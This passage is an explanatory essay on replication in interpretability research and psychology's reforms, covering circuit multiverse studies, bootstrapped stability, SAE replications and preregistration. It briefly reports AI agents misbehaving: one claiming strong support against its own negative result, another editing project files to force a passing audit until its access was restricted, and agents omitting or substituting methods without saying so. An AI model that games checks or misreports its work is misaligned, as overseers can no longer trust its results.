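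Automated researchers make a similar mistake. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looked for the circuit behind the "Mary and John" sentences. The agent's own test showed that its circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published result during training and so knew what it was supposed to find.

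### Twenty tests of an effect that isn't there

At a significance threshold of 5%, each test of a vector that does nothing has a 95% chance of correctly coming out negative. If the researcher runs 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A researcher can easily run twenty tests. Five layers, four strengths and three measures of formality make 60 combinations, and 60 independent tests would give a 95% chance of at least one false success. The real chance is lower because the tests are not independent. Steering at layers 15 and 16, for example, produces similar notes, so those tests tend to succeed or fail together.

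The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to reach p < 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%. It also makes real effects easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It aims to keep the expected share of false results among the reported successes below 5%, and accepts that there may be some. Here are both methods applied to five invented measures of the same steered notes:

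| Measure | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens with "Dear" | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Avoids contractions | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Judge's formality score | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Uses full sentences | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Avoids slang | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises in equal steps from row to row. She finds the last row where the p-value is below its limit and counts that row and every row above it as successes. This gives three successes here, compared with one under Bonferroni.

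Correcting for multiple comparisons matters most in large surveys. Without it, the study of 67 behaviours could have reported up to about 150 false side effects per model by chance.

Both methods need an accurate count of the tests, which the researcher in the example doesn't have. She ran perhaps a dozen, but would have run others if the first ones had gone differently. It is safer to settle every choice on one set of prompts and then run a single test on a new set. AxBench splits its prompts this way for choosing the steering strength. The split would work for her only if she also settled the measure and the rule for excluding prompts before looking at the new prompts, and looked at them only once.

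### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

Another approach is to run every reasonable version of an analysis and see how often the conclusion changes, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) did this for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 Small, having fixed the analysis in advance. Every option came from a published implementation. There were six methods of scoring connections, 22 combinations of ablation method and contrasting prompts, two prompt wordings, five random samples of prompts, four metrics for judging a circuit and three thresholds for how well the circuit must do, which gives 15,840 settings. Mahale left out a seventh scoring method because it crashed every time.

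In 8,279 of the settings, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced one, and a fixed program turned it into a short claim of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The claim stated whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale then computed how often two settings led to different claims:

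share of pairs that differ = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all claims] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of settings that produced a given claim and N is the total number of settings. If five of ten analysts report "early", three report "late" and two report "middle", the share is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90 ≈ 69%.

In the real data, the claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. There were nine different claims, and if they had been equally common, 89% of pairs would have differed. The most common claim, which occurred in 41.1% of settings, was that there was a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, which occurred in 28.5%, was that there was a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their connections.

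Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone made the same choice on one point:

| Choice that everyone shares | Pairs that still differ |
| --- | --- |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Contrasting prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

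Agreeing on the metric helps most, but no single agreement comes close to solving the problem.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a program that labels circuits by size will label these extremes differently. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored what the claims said about size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. This figure better measures whether analysts locate the behaviour in the same part of the model, but it somewhat understates the disagreement because it includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all received the same claim. Among circuits of any one smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs had different claims.

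The full claims from circuits of equal size also differed less often than those from random sets of connections (27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3%), so the methods do find something about the model. This advantage held for circuits of 10 to 200 connections and reversed between 500 and 2,000. The reversal isn't very informative, because a random set of 1,000 connections touches every component, so it always gets the same claim.

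Mahale tested whether circuits with different connections still carried out the same computation by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, but their kappa was 0.015, so nearly all of this agreement was due to chance. The test is weak for the smallest circuits, which make up a third of the total and were right only about half the time, as if guessing between two names. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where circuits were right about 95% of the time, so circuits with different connections don't seem to carry out the same computation.

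The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale states that nobody has tested whether the conclusion holds for larger models. The 73.2% figure also depends on the mix of settings. Almost every circuit passed under one of the four metrics, while 63% to 78% failed under each of the other three, so 52% of the circuits that passed came from that one metric. The calculation weights every surviving setting equally, whereas researchers favour some settings over others. Mahale plans to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, a small model with a different architecture.

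### The same method on slightly different data

Results can also vary for reasons other than the analyst's choices. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard kept the method fixed and varied the prompts. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on three simple tasks. One task was to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

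For each model and task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by bootstrapping (sampling with replacement, so that some prompts repeat and others are left out). They measured the overlap between two resulting circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.561, compared with about 0.8 for freshly generated or reworded prompts. The lower overlap is surprising because bootstrapping introduces no new prompts. The smaller variety of prompts may explain some of the instability, since a bootstrapped dataset contains only about 63% of the originals.

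A connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the average. Measuring every connection exactly is too slow for most purposes, so researchers use a fast approximation, and with one common version the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The search keeps or drops each connection based on these noisy scores, so small changes in them can produce a different circuit.

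Settings mattered here too. On the task with years, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections in the chat version of Llama, and another produced a circuit of ten. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared three connections. Yet each differed from the full model's answer on only about 20% of prompts. A researcher who had found either circuit and checked only how well it matched the full model would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

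Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrapped datasets and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core if the other connections vary between datasets. They also distinguish instability, which more data or a better approximation could reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain.

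### Audits of reports, code and assumptions

A reader can't tell from a paper how many settings the researchers tried or whether their code does what they describe. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI research agents. Half of the AI-produced projects repeated known results, and the other half explored open questions.

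More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions matched the results. These figures are weak evidence about published papers, because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents. The counting method also raises the figures. There were seven reproducibility checks, and a project with an independent 30% chance of failing each would fail at least one 92% of the time. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluation three times and counted a failure in any run as a failure. Some failures were coding errors that the research agents fixed a few steps later.

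One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset the correlation was 0.72, so the unreported choice made the result look worse, but readers couldn't have known that. Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Among the projects by human researchers, one repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. These problems prevent readers from checking the results, but they don't show that the results are wrong.

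Three of the researchers judged the same projects, one person per project, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of checks. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and reported 51 others that they had not. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

Lin and Liu's two coders read only the abstracts of 30 papers and found no section on causal assumptions in any of them. They often disagreed on the other questions. They agreed in 57% of cases (kappa 0.26) on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions even in part, and in 77% (kappa 0.43) on whether it presented a validation score as if it established a cause. The number of papers that presented a score this way was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Their first audit covered only ten papers and had a single coder,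 who also searched the main text. That coder found no paper with a test that could have refuted its causal assumptions, and three that partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were.

### Repeating Anthropic's feature experiments

Replicating a result can mean running the original code again, writing new code for the same experiment, or testing the same claim on another model. Rerunning the code reveals missing files and unreported settings. Writing new code takes longer but is more likely to expose a bug in the original, because it probably won't contain the same one. Using another model tests whether the finding holds beyond the original one.

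Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B instead of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Templeton and colleagues studied, because outsiders have no access to Claude's internals. They used a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of Llama's 32 layers.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A layer-18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences came closer to the topic. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. When they strengthened the feature, the model wrote about coffee.

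Other features were less reliable. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at twice that strength. They also tested five coffee features from layer 18 on words chosen to fit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for a feature about wine and coffee. The labels did not predict which feature would respond most.

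Steering worked best in the middle layers, produced chaotic text in early layers and did little in late ones. Ronge and colleagues also point out a gap in Anthropic's evidence for a "sweet spot" of steering strength. The exam scores in that range show that the model still works, but it would also still work if the features hardly affected it.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked their examples of failure, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, and a much smaller one may well produce cruder features. Ronge and colleagues reply that in safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are concerning. That is a fair objection to relying on a feature's label without testing it, but it doesn't show how many of Anthropic's own labels are wrong.

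### Two explanations of one network

Independent teams sometimes study the same network and disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Both papers had passed peer review. In 2025 a third team, led by Wu (not the Wu behind AxBench), brought the two explanations under a single framework. According to Lan and colleagues, both were partly correct, but the teams' methods differed too much for their results to be compared directly.

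Counting successful and failed replications would have been a poor way to judge this case. If the second team had reported only that the first explanation failed, readers would have rejected it even though it was partly true. The third paper was useful because it explained why each team got the results it did.

### Who replicates, and how often results hold up

In the forum post *zroe1's shortform*, zroe1 reported trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. zroe1 called one "mostly false" and attributed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation setup. The post doesn't name the papers, so nobody can check the claim or tell how many concerned interpretability. A researcher who replied agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well, but said that many partly replicate, and that whether this matters depends on what the original paper claimed.

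*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, says that nobody had yet systematically tried to verify empirical safety papers. Second Look Research now does some of this work. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists its fellowship among the University of Chicago's 2026 programmes. One of the group's published replications tested a claim by Stevinson and colleagues that adversarial attacks, which fool a classifier with small changes to its input, exploit interference between features in superposition. It reproduced all three main claims in small classifiers. The group also reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring models' written reasoning still hold for newer models such as GPT-5.5, though those experiments concern what a model writes and not its activations. Its fellows encountered incomplete code, settings that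 differed from the paper's, and papers with no public code. A smaller project, the Echo Prize, pays people to replicate safety results, starting with students.

AI systems could greatly reduce the effort of replication. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave three systems one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers and asked them to test it without access to the papers or their code. Human experts gave the best system scores of 83% to 92% on four aspects of its work, such as experimental design. These scores measure how well the system carried out the tests, not the share of claims that held up. A failed test of this kind can be misleading, because the system may have run it poorly. When one experiment called for a particular steering method, Claude Code, a general coding agent, substituted another and used a fixed steering strength instead of searching for a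 good one.

Nobody appears to have tried to replicate a random sample of interpretability papers, so the replication rate is unknown. Independent work has supported some findings. Yang and colleagues confirmed that prompting beats activation steering, and Braun and colleagues confirmed that steering vectors often have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. Both findings concern the limits of steering, which other researchers may have been more eager to test. Failed attempts to replicate a positive result are harder to find. Lan and colleagues note that information about such failures often stays in forum threads, chat servers and private messages.

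A first estimate would take only about two to five months of one person's time. According to zroe1, a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid a paper is, so checking 30 randomly chosen papers would take 300 to 750 hours.

### Exploration and hand-picked examples

Much of the work that would fail these standards was exploratory. Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt auditing standards, but they also defend the field's free-form beginnings. They think a new field benefits from starting this way because nobody yet knows what counts as a good experiment. They think researchers have now learned enough to begin setting standards, but that these should be minimal and open to revision, since a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

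Qualitative examples are also useful, because one convincing example is enough to show that something can happen. If strengthening a single feature reliably makes a model write about coffee, then at least one SAE feature can steer a model, however many others the researcher tried first. Requiring a fixed hypothesis would have been pointless when nobody yet knew what the features would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' discovery of the mistranslated training data also began with odd behaviour in a single conversation, and they confirmed the discovery by searching for independent evidence.

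The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has been a prominent critic of this style. Lan and colleagues cite his 2023 writing for the problem of cherry-picking, in which researchers demonstrate a method only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. They also cite it for the argument that interpretability needs the rigour of engineering. The criticism of cherry-picking is much stronger against a claim that a method generally produces interpretable features or reliable steering, because a reader who sees only the best cases can't tell whether they are half of all cases or one in a thousand. It doesn't count against a claim that a feature of some kind exists.

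Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting the cases that fail. For the formality vector, this would take almost no extra work. The researcher could print the first ten steered notes next to the best three and state how many layers, strengths and measures she tried before choosing the ones in the paper.

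## What psychology's replication reforms were and how well they worked

Psychology's replication crisis began around 2011, as psychologists started to find that many published results did not reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) traces the crisis to several events that happened close together. The social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments as evidence that future events can influence people. In one, people were better at recalling words they practised only after the memory test. Diederik Stapel, another prominent social psychologist, confessed to decades of inventing data. Then a team failed to replicate a famous experiment in which reminding people of old age had made them walk more slowly.

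Stapel had faked his results, but nobody accused Bem of fraud, so psychologists had to ask how an honest researcher could gather so much evidence for something almost certainly false.

### False positives from ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, offered an answer. They simulated 15,000 experiments on groups of 20 people, with no real difference between the groups. A single test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. They then gave the imaginary researcher some freedom and counted how often at least one analysis was significant:

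| What the researcher may do | False positives |
| --- | --- |
| A: report either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: adjust for gender, or report an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D: run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

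Simmons and colleagues also tried this on real students. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. The Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04), though a song can't change anyone's age. This first account left out a third song and many other questions the students had answered, including one about the square root of 100. It also left out that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

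Psychologists now call this p-hacking. The simulations show how much damage it can do, but not how common it was. In a survey that Nelson and colleagues cite, about 65% of psychologists admitted leaving a measure out of a report, though not necessarily every time. In the largest survey of such practices, by Schneider and colleagues (2023), the share of researchers who had ever used a practice was about three times the share of occasions on which they used it.

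P-hacking would also explain why nearly all published psychology experiments succeeded, even though most psychology experiments were too small to detect the effects researchers were looking for. The usual explanation was that researchers didn't publish their failures. Nelson and colleagues argue that researchers instead kept reanalysing a failed study until it worked, then published it as a success. This would explain why experienced psychologists never learned from failure that their samples were too small. But the argument rests on how researchers plausibly behave, and it doesn't rule out that many failed studies also went unpublished.

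### Replication rates in 2015 and 2026

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) gave the first large estimate of how many findings replicate. The Open Science Collaboration, organised by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could get them. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The replications' effects were on average half as large as the original effects.

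The newest large estimate of replicability comes from SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of all the papers and 49.0% of the 58 psychology papers. For nearly 10% of all the papers, they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

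The two projects chose their papers differently, so the rise from 36% to 49% is not evidence that psychology improved. The SCORE papers also come mostly from before the reforms spread. *Means to valuable exploration* (Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a sample of 188 psychology articles from 2014 to 2017, of which only 3% included a statement on preregistration.

The replication rate also depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original success towards the result. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A replication that finds a much larger effect than the original also fails that test.

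Some decline was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, which are more likely than negative ones to be partly due to luck. They also stress that one failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim right either, since both studies may use the same faulty measure.

### Plans made before the data

Preregistration targets choices that depend on the results. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* gives the example of a study with five decisions to make and five defensible options for each, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 different analyses. A researcher who has registered one of them can't quietly switch to whichever works best. She also can't invent a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction, a practice known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). She may still explore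 the data, as long as she tells readers which analyses she planned.

Simmons and colleagues had at first proposed a milder reform than preregistration, asking authors to list every measure and condition, explain when they stopped collecting data, and report the results with and without any exclusions. Preregistration adds a document that readers can check these statements against.

Registered reports address publication bias, which a plan alone does not. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and authors tend not to submit negative ones. Registered reports split peer review into two stages. Reviewers first judge the question, the methods and the planned analysis. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check only whether the authors followed it and whether the conclusions follow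 from the data. The main drawback is that researchers must wait for the first review before starting the study.

The *European Journal of Parapsychology* used a version of this format from 1976 to the early 1990s, but few other scientists noticed. Two psychology and neuroscience journals revived it in 2013, and by about 2021 more than 300 journals offered it.

### Sample size and power

The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Psychologists usually aim for at least 80%. To compare two groups at p < 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

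n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect size, d, is Cohen's d. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 63 people per group. For an effect half as large, it gives 251, because halving d quadruples the required sample.

With 20 people per group, as in the simulations, a study would detect an effect of 0.5 only about a third of the time, and would overestimate the effect whenever it did. In a sample that small, the observed difference has to be above about 0.6 to be significant, so a true effect of 0.5 can reach significance only when chance inflates it. Larger samples reduce both missed effects and overestimation.

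This also makes failed replications harder to interpret. Suppose a replicator recruits 63 people per group because the published effect was 0.5, but the true effect is 0.25. The replication has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. Tyner and colleagues used much larger samples, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. But the median correlation fell to roughly 40% of its original size, and by the same arithmetic, a study with that much power has only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect that much smaller. Some of the effects that failed to replicate may therefore be real but much smaller than the original papers reported.

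### Checks by other researchers

Sharing data and code lets other people find mistakes and try analyses that the original researchers left out. The chapter on preregistration describes a 2015 trial of a mathematics app for children, by Berkowitz and colleagues. They reported that children whose families frequently used the app made greater gains than the control group. Because they had shared their data, another psychologist, Michael Frank, could compare everyone who received the app with the control group, and he found no significant difference. Without a preregistered plan, nobody can tell whether the researchers chose their analysis because of its result.

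SCORE also measured how often such checks are possible. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Miske and colleagues then tried to reproduce the published numbers of 143 papers from the same data:

| What was available | Approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
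| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Only public sources from which to rebuild the dataset | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A missing dataset also makes even a correct result hard to reproduce.

In a multi-laboratory replication, many laboratories follow the same protocol and pool their results to check whether a finding depends on one laboratory's small sample or particular way of running the study. Vohs and colleagues (2021) used this design to test ego depletion, the once popular idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Dozens of earlier papers had reported an effect, but across 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 participants it was about 0.06 standard deviations, close to zero.

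Even with a large sample and honest researchers, the answer may depend on who analyses the data. To measure this in SCORE, Aczel and colleagues gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who worked independently. Only 34% of the new analyses gave an effect size within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's scale, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite.

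A multiverse analysis addresses the same problem but needs only one team. According to the chapter on preregistration, the versions of the analysis are rarely all equally reasonable, so counting how many succeed can mislead. The team can also introduce bias by choosing which versions to include after seeing their results.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study or an analysis together, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss the outcome. Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, reported with Angus Deaton in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only for the least happy fifth or so of people,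 so each side had been partly right. Two more rival studies might never have shown this.

### Evidence that the reforms work

If registered reports reduce p-hacking and publication bias, they should contain more negative results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

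Some of that gap may reflect what researchers choose to submit. Those who expect a negative result have a good reason to pick a format that guarantees publication, and many registered reports were replications of findings that someone already doubted. But even among the 30 registered reports of original research, only half had a positive result. Selection alone could explain the difference from 96% only if researchers were saving remarkably many unlikely hypotheses for this format. It is more plausible that ordinary papers overstate how often psychologists are right.

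Registered reports have fewer positive results, but they don't seem to be worse studies. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate published papers on 19 qualities, after hiding some of the signs of which papers were registered reports. The registered reports scored higher on average on every quality, though the difference wasn't clear for novelty or creativity. On a scale of differences from −4 to 4, they scored about 1 point higher for the rigour of their methods and 0.7 higher for overall quality. Raters who were sceptical of registered reports or neutral about them also rated them higher, so enthusiasm for the format doesn't explain the result.

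Medicine made registration compulsory before psychology adopted it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials of treatments for cardiovascular disease from before and after 2000, when registration became compulsory. The treatment showed a benefit in 17 of 30 earlier trials (57%) and in 2 of 25 later ones (8%). A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but other things changed besides registration. For example, ordinary care may have improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help.

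The evidence that preregistration works without guaranteed publication is weaker. Toth and colleagues (2021) found significant results less often in preregistered studies (48%) than in others (66%), while van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found no such difference. However, van den Akker's team also counted many hypotheses that the papers never mentioned in their introductions or discussions. Researchers have less reason to p-hack those hypotheses, so including them could have hidden a real difference.

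None of these comparisons assigned researchers to a format at random. People who choose registered reports may be more careful, or may study different questions, whatever format they use. Few scientists would agree to a proper experiment, which would require some to preregister everything, others to publish only registered reports, and others to do neither, and would then follow their theories for years to see which survived.

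### Vague plans and changes to them

A plan can expose a change only if it is specific. Researchers had coders rate 300 preregistrations and concluded in *Psychological Methods* that many contain too little information, especially those that use the short template from the registry AsPredicted. Simonsohn (2024), who helped design the template, defended it in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*.

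Simonsohn looked at the AsPredicted plan with the lowest rating, equivalent to 8 out of 100. The researchers predicted that circling the word "we" instead of "I" would improve people's memory for where things are, particularly among white participants. The plan also gave the measure, the two conditions, the analysis and a sample size of about 130. Simonsohn summarised all this in 49 words, and he points out that these details rule out all four of the practices from the 2011 simulations. He concedes that the plan didn't state whom the researchers might exclude and left the analysis somewhat unclear. They could therefore still have p-hacked by dropping inconvenient participants, but they had far fewer options than without a plan.

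Simonsohn also found that 85% of the plans from a rival registry came from a contest that paid authors $1,000 if their plan passed a check for detail and they published the study. The contest undermines the comparison between the registries. It matters less for the finding that many plans are vague, although the coders also marked plans down for omitting conventions that almost everyone follows, such as the 5% significance threshold.

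Researchers also often depart from their preregistered plans. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) cites one count that found at least one deviation in 59% of 98 psychology studies and another that found at least one in 93% of 27. These figures include disclosed deviations, which are often harmless. Undisclosed ones are a bigger problem, because readers can notice them only by comparing the paper with the plan, and few people read the plans. Höfler and colleagues add that a researcher can preregister a study and then publish it only if it succeeds. Registered reports make this less likely, but researchers can still leave a paper unfinished.

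### Severity of a test

The most fundamental objection concerns the purpose of preregistration. Some of its defenders, notably Daniël Lakens, argue that it lets others judge how severe a test was. In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it probably would have failed had it been false. A false hypothesis has a 95% chance of failing a single test at the 5% level. That chance falls to about 86% if a researcher runs three independent tests and reports only the one that worked, and to 39% if the researcher uses all four freedoms in the simulations. A preregistered plan helps readers judge which of these figures is closest to the actual chance.

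Rubin's first objection is that Karl Popper, whom advocates of preregistration often cite, meant something else by severity:

severity = p(e given h and b) / p(e given b)

Here e is the evidence, h is the hypothesis and b is background knowledge. If a theory gives a result an 80% chance and people who don't hold the theory would give it 20%, the severity is 4. If they would give it 75%, the severity is only about 1.07. The formula doesn't include when the researcher thought of the hypothesis, so a plan can't change the severity. Popper thought that other scientists protect against bias by criticising the theory and testing it against its rivals.

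Rubin is right about the formula, but critics can only discuss evidence they know about. If a researcher measured five things and reported only the one that fitted, the evidence in the formula should include the other four, and a plan is one of the few ways critics can learn about them.

His second objection applies to Mayo's account too. Suppose a researcher plans a standard test that assumes the two groups have equal variance. The data violate this assumption, so she switches to a version that doesn't make it. This is good practice, but with different data she would have kept the original test or made some other sensible change. Nobody can list all the changes she might have made, so the true rate of false positives is unknown. Rubin concludes that a plan that permits deviations is no more informative about severity than no plan at all.

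That conclusion is too strong. An error rate that nobody can calculate exactly may still be much lower than 61%. If a researcher discloses changing one test and shows that both versions give almost the same p-value, the change is not a serious worry. Lakens recommends this kind of comparison. Höfler and colleagues consider deviations acceptable unless researchers make them to get a smaller p-value, though they admit that this motive is hard to check.

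### What preregistration cannot mend

Preregistration doesn't fix a weak theory. A researcher can preregister a guess, confirm it with a large sample and still have no idea why it came true. Scheel and colleagues' complaint about weak derivation chains applies here too. Rubin worries that preregistration gives such a guess more credit than it deserves. He also suggests that researchers may become attached to their plans and overlook better analyses, though he doesn't claim that anyone has measured this.

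Defenders of preregistration mostly accept that it does not supply good theories, because it was never meant to. Registered reports do somewhat more, since reviewers can criticise a measure or a prediction while researchers can still change it. Höfler and colleagues want psychologists to publish more openly exploratory work, so that nobody needs to disguise a new idea as a successful prediction.

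The most direct test of the reforms ended badly. *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) described how four laboratories discovered 16 new effects using preregistration, large samples and open methods, then tried to replicate one another's discoveries. It reported success in 86% of attempts, with effects nearly as large as the originals. Nosek and Leif Nelson, two leading reformers, were coauthors.

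Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then examined the project's public records. The laboratories had preregistered the individual experiments but not the overall analysis behind the paper's main claim, although the paper said they had. The project had originally set out to study a different question, whether effects shrink each time someone repeats an experiment. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice also listed concerns that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data. The authors agreed that their statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the other concerns.

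Even without the problems over preregistration, the 86% wouldn't have been a fair measure of what the reforms achieve. The project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way, so it couldn't have shown which of the reforms, if any, made a difference. The retraction doesn't mean that the 16 effects were false or that the replications failed.

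## Experiments on models with predictions fixed in advance

Machine-learning researchers began trying preregistration while psychologists were still measuring how well it worked. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS (2020) described the first as a "full pilot study" that followed a small trial in computer vision. Reviewers judged the argument for an experiment and its design instead of comparing numerical results, much as they would for a registered report. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) collects the papers, including one on the first pool of examples in active learning, where the algorithm selects which examples to label. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists preregistration questions for different kinds of study in natural language processing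 and argues for registered reports.

Other papers doubted that preregistration suits machine learning research. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that even psychologists disagree about preregistering computational work, and suggests registering the procedure for tuning a model when researchers can't specify the settings in advance. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people used "preregistration" both for plans that reviewers had approved and for plans that nobody had reviewed.

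The workshops did not make preregistration routine. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) were still proposing to introduce it. They suggested that researchers register the question, data and measures before training any model, then register the chosen model before using the test data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) again asked conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard. By then, some researchers who intervene on models had started preregistering their experiments anyway.

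### Sign errors in five models

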